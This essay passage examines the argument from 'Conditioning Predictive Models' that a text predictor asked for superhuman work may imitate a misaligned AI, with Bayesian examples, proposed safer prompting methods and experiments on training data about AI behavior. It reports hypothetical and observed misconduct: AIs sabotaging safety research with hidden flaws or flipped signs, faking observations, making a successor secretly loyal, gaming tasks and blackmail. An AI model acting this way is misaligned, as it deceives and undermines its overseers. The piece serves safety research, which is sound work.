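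On the rival view, the network's skill depends on whether conditions resemble those of its training, such as having room to reason before it answers. A genius persona would then change the tone of the answers without improving them, and would make them worse if it led the model to skip its usual reasoning. Asking which character is the most capable would make little sense, since they would all use the same skills. If training has instead taught the network to switch characters, it may already use the most successful one for each familiar kind of problem, so a prompt would again add little.

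All of these views predict that persona prompts will add little on mathematics and programming, so the small effects found in recent assistants don't favor any of them. Tasks that developers haven't trained the assistants on would be more informative. If the choice of expert character affects performance on those tasks when the amount of reasoning is the same, that would support the persona selection model. If only the reasoning matters, that would favor the rival view.

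## Why a predictor asked for superhuman work may imitate a misaligned AI

When a network voices a superintelligence badly, the user mostly risks getting a useless answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a worse possibility. A user asks for outstanding research without mentioning AI, and the network produces its guess at what a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) would have written. The argument goes like this:

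1. A predictor treats its prompt as evidence and infers what kind of source would have produced such a text.
2. The better the text, the more likely it is that its source is an AI.
3. Some of the AIs that might have written it are misaligned.
4. So a request for superhuman work may return the predictor's guess at a misaligned AI's output.

### From a text to its source

If you knew that people would dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you could infer that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly, a good predictor can infer from a prompt that opens with a brilliant proof that somebody was able to write one. The predictor sums over possible writers, as described earlier, but the list now includes AIs.

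A predictor's inferences depend on the information it has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of its first author, Evan Hubinger, moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might give more weight to the possibility that he left because of an earthquake.

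Chess illustrates the second premise. In 1990 the most likely players of an exceptionally strong game were two exceptional people. By 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly involved a machine. The moves could be identical in both years, but by 2022 many more machines could play them. As AI systems improve, strong proofs and programs should also become more likely to come from AIs. AIs also write a growing share of the internet, which makes an AI author more likely even for a mediocre article.

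The researchers saw something like this inference in a version of GPT-3.5. At temperature zero, the model wrote a short article under the heading "The future of AI". They then had it complete the sentence "This article was written by", and it answered "an AI writer". When they put the same words before the article, it answered "Sophia". (This is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so even that answer is ambiguous.)

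The model may have noticed that its own article read like machine writing, but there are other explanations. AI-written articles may typically end with a line naming the author. OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. When the researchers repeated the test later, they got different text even at temperature zero, so something about the model had apparently changed. The transcript illustrates how a model might infer that its own text was machine-written, but it's weak evidence that models do this.

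If models do make this inference, the evidence can build up during a long answer. A network that is better at recognizing machine-written text than at avoiding producing it will assign a higher probability to an AI author with every page it writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts that recognition will generally be the easier skill, for the same reason that checking the factors of a large number is easier than finding them.

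### Two requests compared

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the difficulty of a request matters. For two possible kinds of author,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{human})}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds that the author is an AI before the predictor considers the text. The second compares how often each kind of author produces such a text. The numbers below are invented for a case where 1% of authors are AIs.

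| | Modest request | Superhuman request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a human author produces the result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that an AI author produces it | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability that the author is an AI | about 5% | about 99% |

In this example, the superhuman task is harder than the modest one for both AIs and humans. But an AI is five times as likely as a human to produce the modest result and ten thousand times as likely to produce the superhuman one, and these ratios determine how strongly each result suggests an AI author.

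An AI author may not be misaligned. If a tenth of the AIs are misaligned, and they are as likely as the others to produce the text, the probability of a misaligned author is about 0.5% for the modest request and 10% for the superhuman one. Both probabilities could be higher if misaligned AIs have more reason to write such things. For example, a misaligned AI might publish AI safety research designed to mislead anyone whose predictor later reproduced it. Even a 0.5% risk adds up over many samples, since a user who draws 200 independent samples should expect about one to imitate a misaligned AI.

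A predictor can imitate a misaligned superintelligence without having read anything by one. It only needs to give some probability to one existing, and a text that people would be very unlikely to write raises that probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore predicts that this imitation will happen before any misaligned superintelligence exists.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a predictor to make AI safer. People most need safety research if misaligned AIs are likely, but an accurate predictor will then imitate them often, so its research can't be trusted. The predictor will seldom imitate one if misaligned AIs are unlikely, but in that case the world was already fairly safe.

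### The difference between a claim and a result

The table assumes that the predictor has conclusive evidence that the superhuman result exists. But the user doesn't have the result yet, so the prompt can contain only a title or a description. People often write false titles, so a title doesn't prove that the result exists.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model produced text that began by explaining that there is no single solution. When the researchers added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model produced text that claimed to present a full solution and outlined the report in general terms. The addition seems to have changed the kind of document the model was predicting. The researchers acknowledge that they had an article claiming to solve the problem but did not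 know whether it was the model's best attempt.

False claims change the calculation. Suppose that one human author in a thousand would put the title on a hoax, a story or a mistaken proof, and ignore false claims by AIs. The predictor should then assign a probability of about 91% to a human with a false claim, 9% to an AI and less than 0.1% to a human with a real result. The user will probably get fiction or nonsense, as Nardo and Karpathy would expect.

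To rule out fiction, *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests adding evidence to the prompt, such as detailed technical reviews, reports in reliable newspapers and signed statements from experts. But ruling out novelists and cranks makes an AI author more likely. If the evidence makes a false claim 10,000 times less likely and leaves real results unaffected, the probability of an AI author rises from 9% to about 99%. A novelist may also write about a misaligned superintelligence, such as HAL, but usually isn't trying to deceive readers about how to build a safe computer.

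### A floor under the probability

A user might try to avoid this by describing a world where nobody could have built a powerful AI, perhaps by including news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a prompt can only supply observations like these reports, and a superintelligent AI might be able to fake them.

Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to a misaligned superintelligence already existing, an event called $M$. If the prompt contains observations $o$, then

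$$P(M \mid o) = \frac{q \, P(o \mid M)}{P(o)}$$

Suppose that such an AI could arrange any observation and knew which ones people would put in their prompts. Then $P(o \mid M)$ is about 1. Since $P(o)$ can't be more than 1, no report about chip factories can bring the resulting probability below $q$, and a report of something unlikely will raise it above $q$.

In the next table, $q$ is one in a thousand. The left column gives the probability that the observations would arise without such an AI.

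| Without a misaligned superintelligence | Probability that one is behind the text |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A request becomes dangerous roughly when the thing requested is less likely than the existence of an AI that might have faked it. The relevant value of $q$ is the model's own, which users may not know. It could be quite high by the time such a powerful predictor exists, if only because the predictor can't determine what other AI companies have made. Users may also misjudge how unlikely their scenario is. A model that understands international politics better than they do might assign nuclear war an extremely low probability, and so rate a prompt describing one as more likely to be faked than they expected.

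The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that $P(o \mid M)$ is about 1. An AI that could fake anything would have countless options, and it might prefer to leave no trace. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that the floor falls if this probability is lower. If the AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing these particular observations, the last row of the table would drop from 99.9% to about 50%, and the middle row from 50% to 0.1%. So the floor may not matter for moderately ambitious requests, but it remains a serious problem for a result that would otherwise be a one-in-a-million event.

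The predictor might also infer a more innocent explanation for a surprising result. For example, an excellent paper on AI safety might come from a world where the field had started earlier or attracted more talented people. The predictor should favor that explanation if it is more likely than a hidden superintelligence.

### Requests for text from later dates

Asking for a text from 2060 increases the danger, because there will probably be more AIs by then, and more powerful ones. If the model's prior is that half of all authors in 2060 are AIs, the probability that an AI wrote the requested text rises from 5% to 83%, even for the modest request in the first table.

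Asking for the same result today doesn't necessarily help, because people have had less time to produce it, which makes a human author less likely too. A full solution to AI alignment that appeared overnight would be stranger than one that followed thirty years of work, and might suggest that a hidden AI produced it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes no position on whether the present or the future is safer. The date will make little difference if a model treats a text dated 2060 as something a person wrote today.

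### How dangerous a weak imitation could be

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model far from superintelligent can still be dangerous when it imitates a misaligned superintelligence. It only needs to understand that such an AI could exist and might try to do harm. The paper compares the model to a human safety researcher who tries to act exactly as a malicious superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. The paper adds that hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival.

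The computing limit applies here too, so an imitation can deceive people only as well as the network can. If the network can't find an argument that persuades every reader, its character won't find one either, even if a real superintelligence would. The paper accepts that a weaker model wouldn't reproduce a superintelligence's output exactly, but most of its analysis assumes that looking at an imitation of that output is always fatal. That may be a sensible precaution with an extremely capable network, but it greatly overstates the danger from one of ordinary ability.

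Hubinger says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that even a "really dumb" model can try to write what a superintelligent AI would write, but will be very bad at it. This is compatible with his earlier warning, because a bad imitation of a superintelligence can still be a competent imitation of someone who wants to do harm.

Doing harm often takes less skill than doing the job properly. In the discussion of that essay, Hubinger points out that an AI could sabotage safety research just by flipping the sign on some experiments, so that a harmful method looks helpful. A network that can write a thousand-line program can probably also write one with a hidden flaw. The computing limit doesn't protect the user from this, because the network already has the skill it needs.

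The harm depends mainly on how well people check the work. If a reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws, a character who plants one flaw in each of 50 reports will get about five past the reviewer. People who ask for superhuman work often struggle to check it, because they couldn't do it themselves. A request beyond the network's ability may also lead it to imitate a misaligned author without improving the work.

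### Whether models infer hidden sources

The argument depends on models making fairly sophisticated inferences about where texts come from. Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, considers the objection that language models may be closer to a collection of heuristics that react to text without a deeper understanding of the world. Such a model would respond to a request for a great proof with phrases that usually appear in proofs, without inferring anything about the author.

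Rubi Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 paper, replies that understanding causes is so useful for prediction that models will have to develop it before they become dangerous. If they don't, people will have more time to try other approaches. The argument is plausible for models that gain their abilities by predicting text, but less convincing for models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, which might become very good at mathematics without getting better at working out who wrote a document.

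There is good evidence that networks infer some hidden traits of a speaker. For example, the chess network estimated its players' skill without being given their ratings. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a more worrying example, in which further training can change which character a model infers it is playing, even when every training example looks harmless on its own. The model combines clues from the examples with what it already knows and infers a whole personality or worldview.

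These examples support a limited form of the first premise, that a network can infer from clues in a text what kind of person would have written it. The full argument also requires the network to infer from a text's quality that an AI wrote it, and then to infer that AI's hidden motives. Neither example tests these steps. Researchers could test the first by giving a base model proofs of increasing difficulty and comparing the probabilities it assigns to a human and an AI byline.

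If a model infers that the author is an AI, it might also produce worse work without becoming malicious. One critic who commented on Hudson's essay suggested that models might detect that they are AIs and then perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Older and weaker AIs wrote much of the AI text that a model has read, so it may associate AI authors with mediocre work. This should matter most for modest requests, because convincing evidence of superhuman quality in the prompt makes mediocre AIs unlikely authors.

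The same critic thought it obviously possible that language models generalize by something like conditioning, but found many of the 2023 paper's other ideas dubious or overconfident. Another commenter still thought that a pure predictor imitating a deceptive AI was a "huge and important problem". Hudson reports that the paper drew mostly positive reactions but little discussion, and that most of its authors had moved on to other work by 2024.

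### Whether assistants are still predictors

Another doubt is that an assistant trained by reinforcement learning may no longer be predicting anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says it is plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, with the training acting like a very detailed prompt.

Some mathematics supports this view. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original model's. The paper cites a result by Korbak and colleagues that the ideal outcome of such training has the form of Bayes' rule. If the original model gives a text $x$ the probability $\pi_0(x)$, the ideal new model gives it

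$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_0(x) \, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward plays the part of the evidence. If $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of reward makes a text about 22,000 times as likely relative to others. Rewarding work that only very capable AIs tend to produce would then favor those AIs as authors, just as a prompt that described the work would. Developers also can't tell from the rewards which author they have selected. An AI that is helpful and an AI that pretends to be helpful could earn the same score.

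This result describes an ideal that real training only approximates, and the paper also describes how training could produce something else. To predict people, a network needs some machinery for working out how to achieve goals, since people do this all the time. Reinforcement learning might use that machinery directly to earn rewards and discard the rest of the character. Changing the author implied by the prompt would then have little effect on the system's goals.

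Developers also train most assistants to answer as AIs. A request for superhuman work therefore can't shift them from imitating a human author to imitating an AI, but it might still affect which kind of AI they imitate. Hubinger restates the argument in this form in his 2025 essay and says he still thinks it is correct. He imagines four characters that a model could play. Two are less capable than humans and take their traits from fiction about AIs. The other two are superintelligent and based on the model's prediction of how real superintelligences would behave. Each pair has one aligned and one misaligned character.

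When developers train a weak model by reinforcement learning, the superintelligent characters get little reward because the model plays them badly. As the model improves, they start to get more reward than the fictional ones, so training favors them. Hubinger worries most about the misaligned superintelligent character, which could be much better at hiding its goals. He thinks the misaligned behavior researchers had seen by then, such as blackmail, came from something closer to the misaligned fictional character. That behavior was exaggerated, and the models often wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning.

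A commenter on the essay replied that misaligned characters come from the training text and are therefore about as capable as humans. The text contains hardly any examples of how a misaligned superintelligence behaves, so a model imitating one would more likely be incoherent and "say smart-sounding things" than be superintelligent. Hubinger agreed that a model would need a lot of training before it literally predicted a future superintelligence, but he expects developers to do a lot of it. He thinks the mixture of characters will shift gradually as the required capability rises, without needing a sudden jump from fiction to superintelligence.

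The critic's point is stronger for prompting than for training, because reinforcement learning can improve the character's abilities while its motives still come from the network's prediction of what such an AI would want.

Hubinger considers another danger, which doesn't depend on imitation, more likely. With enough reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, a model may stop playing characters and become an agent with lasting goals of its own. In early 2024 he estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from this danger at 20–25%, and from misaligned characters at 10–15%. His estimate for misalignment from prediction training alone was 5–10%, but he had lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025 because much larger models had continued to behave like predictors.

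## Ways of asking more safely, and the evidence on them

If asking a predictor for superhuman work can make it imitate a misaligned AI, the natural remedy is to make it more likely to imitate a safer author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several ways to do this and raises an objection to each.

### Making a human author more likely

A user can describe a world in which nobody could have built a powerful AI. Besides the destroyed chip factories, the researchers suggest a solar flare, a long slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working. In the war scenario, the model would predict what the survivors write. As before, the risk still can't fall below a minimum set by the probability the model already gives to a hidden superintelligence.

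That floor should be lower for a model trained only on older text. For example, developers could train a model on text up to 2015 and ask only for work dated between then and now. Suppose a model trained on current text assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a hidden superintelligence, and the 2015 model assigns one in a million. If people would produce the requested result one time in 10,000, the probability that such an AI produced it is about 91% for the first model and 1% for the second. The drawback is that the 2015 model can't learn from anything people have written since then.

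Developers could avoid that drawback by training on all the text and prompting the model with an altered past. But a model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so it may treat a report of one as fiction or as an attempt to deceive it. A model might also treat its own existence as given and predict only histories that lead to the invention of powerful AI.

Another option is to remove text written by AIs from the training data but keep text about them. The network might then learn that people wrote everything it has to predict, no matter how many AIs exist. This requires a nearly perfect filter, because any AI-written text that gets through contradicts that rule. Nobody knows how to make a network learn this rule rather than another that fits the same data. A superintelligence that wanted to get a text past the filter could also persuade a person to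 write it.

Even if these methods work, they can't safely get anything beyond what people could do. The researchers set that limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. Another problem is that a model predicting a helpful person will say it is human when asked. It could instead be prompted to predict a person pretending to be an AI, but such a strange prompt might itself make the model more likely to predict an AI author.

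### Making a well-behaved AI more likely

A user could instead accept that an AI may be the author and try to make that AI an aligned one. The prompt might report that every major company has adopted a particular safe method of building AI. One objection is that this requires knowing of a safe method, and anyone who knows one could just use it. The researchers reply that a prompt can describe conditions that are hard to arrange in reality, such as close cooperation between rival companies, and can report that a method worked without explaining it in detail. The report should make the predictor more confident in the method if it was unsure, but if it was certain that the method fails, it will infer a mistake or a deception. The researchers think this approach works better as a backup, in case a prompt meant to exclude AIs doesn't exclude them all.

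The user could also ask the model how to prompt it safely. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve the whole alignment problem, so a good answer is weaker evidence that the author being predicted is an AI. But the user still has to trust whoever the model is predicting when it answers.

Finally, the user could accept only proofs that a program can check, regardless of the author's motives. The researchers object that hardly anything people want from a powerful AI comes in that form, and that a malicious text could still manipulate its readers. The first objection is weaker for mathematics, where Lean can check proofs.

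### Asking for no more than the model can do

The simplest remedy is to ask for work no better than the model can produce. Asking for more won't improve the work, but it still makes the model more likely to simulate an AI author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore advises staying on the "capability elicitation frontier", which means asking for exactly the best work the model can do.

To find the frontier, an evaluator writes a list of requests, each describing a less likely text than the last, and measures the model's performance on each. The evaluator stops when performance stops rising. Here is an invented example with programming problems:

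| Solution requested | Problems solved | Model's probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| A competent student's | 48% | 1% |
| An experienced engineer's | 61% | 2% |
| A leading expert's | 70% | 5% |
| An elite team's, after five years of work | 71% | 40% |
| One that no human could write | 70% | 98% |

The evaluator should choose the leading expert. With 200 problems, chance moves each score by about three points, so the team's extra point is within that variation. The method doesn't need the last column, which the evaluator wouldn't normally see.

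The method requires the evaluator to send at least one request from beyond the frontier to see that scores have stopped rising, although a program can score the answer without anybody reading it. Scoring is hardest for the work people most want, such as safety research.

An evaluator who stops at the first plateau can also miss an ability. A network that had learned to factor large numbers from Yudkowsky's tables might give equally poor answers when playing a student, an engineer and an expert, so the evaluator would stop before discovering that it could factor them.

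The list would probably be short for current assistants. Expert personas have changed these assistants' scores so little that performance may stop rising at the first or second request, in which case this rule would give no reason to ask for a superhuman author.

### Splitting the work and feeding results back

If a research problem is too large for one modest request, the user can divide it into parts, request each part separately, and combine the answers. The user then never has to request a very unlikely text, but the small risk in each request adds up. The risk doesn't add up if the model's predictions already settle whether a misaligned AI would be behind such texts, and only the user is unsure. Then either all the samples are safe or none are, so drawing 200 is no riskier than drawing one.

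The researchers warn against using one answer as the input for the next request. Suppose a user asks for a year of research, then pastes the result into a new prompt with the same starting date and asks for another year's work. The new prompt describes a year of research that appeared overnight. Suppose also that people have a 1 in 100 chance of producing each installment in the time available, and that the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden superintelligence that could fake them all. The probability that the superintelligence faked the work is then 9% after one installment, 91% after two and 99.9% after three.

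The model should eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier installments. This isn't entirely reassuring, because the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned. A model that has identified the text as its own also has very little to constrain how it continues, since anything it writes is a correct prediction of what it would write.

This advice seems to rule out modern reasoning models, which read their own output at every step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that step-by-step reasoning will probably be necessary, and asks only that users make sure the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner. Reasoning within a single text is also less dangerous than pasting results into a new prompt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a page that a well-calibrated predictor writes next, then

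$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,P(\text{AI} \mid x, y) = P(\text{AI} \mid x)$$

Suppose a model puts the probability of an AI author at 10% before writing a page. After reading the page back, it might put the probability at 2.5% for four pages in five and 40% for the rest. The average is still 10%, so length alone does not raise suspicion. As described earlier, real models may instead become more suspicious with every page.

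Selection also breaks the rule. Suppose a scaffold has the model write many versions of a page and builds on the most brilliant fifth. If those are also the pages that look most like an AI's work, the next round starts at 40%. Many agent systems select this way, by voting or by having reviewers reject weak drafts. Developers who then train a model on the selected drafts directly teach it to predict AI-written text.

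Predicting a human reasoner could avoid some of this, but a person breaks a problem into pieces that suit people. A model may need different pieces because its strengths and weaknesses are different. The researchers call this a serious problem for their approach.

Most assistants and agents now work under instructions that call them AIs, so it is too late to stop the underlying models from predicting what an AI author would write. Developers may still be able to influence what sort of AI the models predict.

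### Stories about AI as training data

Alexander Turner, who collected GPT-3 transcripts in 2020 under the name TurnTrout, drew attention to one such influence in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model trained on many accounts of misaligned AIs will behave more like them when it plays an AI. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

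AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an early experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents that described Claude as constantly gaming its tasks to get a high score, and another on documents that described it as never doing so. The first copy gamed a difficult task more often. But post-training aimed at the model's behavior removed most of the difference. The invented documents were also concentrated rather than scattered through ordinary training text. AI Futures Project concludes that post-training matters much more than stories do. It has a stake in the question, since critics had told it to stop publishing a scenario about misaligned AI.

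In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots, all written by other language models.

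Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook that the team hadn't used for the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices each model made before post-training.

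| Training data | Situations like those in the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. It also helped on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorized the right choice for each situation.

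The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the ordinary model was already close to guessing, and the bad examples may only have brought it closer. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered model is better evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions.

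All four models then had the same post-training, which didn't include reinforcement learning on checked answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model with good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behavior more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. In other versions, where the bad examples came only near the end of the base model's training, the harm lasted through post-training.

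Good examples can also be added late in training. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of its base training made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. Developers could therefore add such documents to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

The documents reduced the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers call this drop minimal, but some scores fell further. The model that saw good examples throughout dropped from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

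The researchers trained each mixture only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their models were too small for long tasks with tools, so the test measures which of two actions a model picks, not what it would do as an agent. Good examples also failed to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after further training on narrowly unsafe data. The AI Futures Project expects future AIs to get their goals mainly from reinforcement learning on hard problems, which this study left out.

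### The part of the imitation argument these experiments test

The experiments are relevant to the probability the model assigns to an AI author being misaligned. In the earlier example of a superhuman request, a tenth of AI authors were misaligned. If good examples in the training data reduced that share to a fiftieth, the chance of a misaligned author would fall from about 10% to about 2%. A prompt about safe AI companies is meant to have the same effect.

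It may not carry over to a superintelligence, though. A model could learn that ordinary AI assistants behave well and still expect a superintelligent one to deceive people. The questions can't rule this out, because an AI that was only pretending to be aligned would choose the same answers as an aligned one.

The experiments also don't test whether excellent work leads a model to infer an AI author, because the prompts said that the model was an AI. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this by removing that statement. They could ask the models to continue a report whose anonymous author faces one of the same choices, and describe the author's earlier work as more brilliant in some prompts than in others. If the models trained on good examples and those trained on bad ones behave alike when the author seems ordinary, but diverge as the author seems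 more brilliant, they are probably inferring that the author is an AI.
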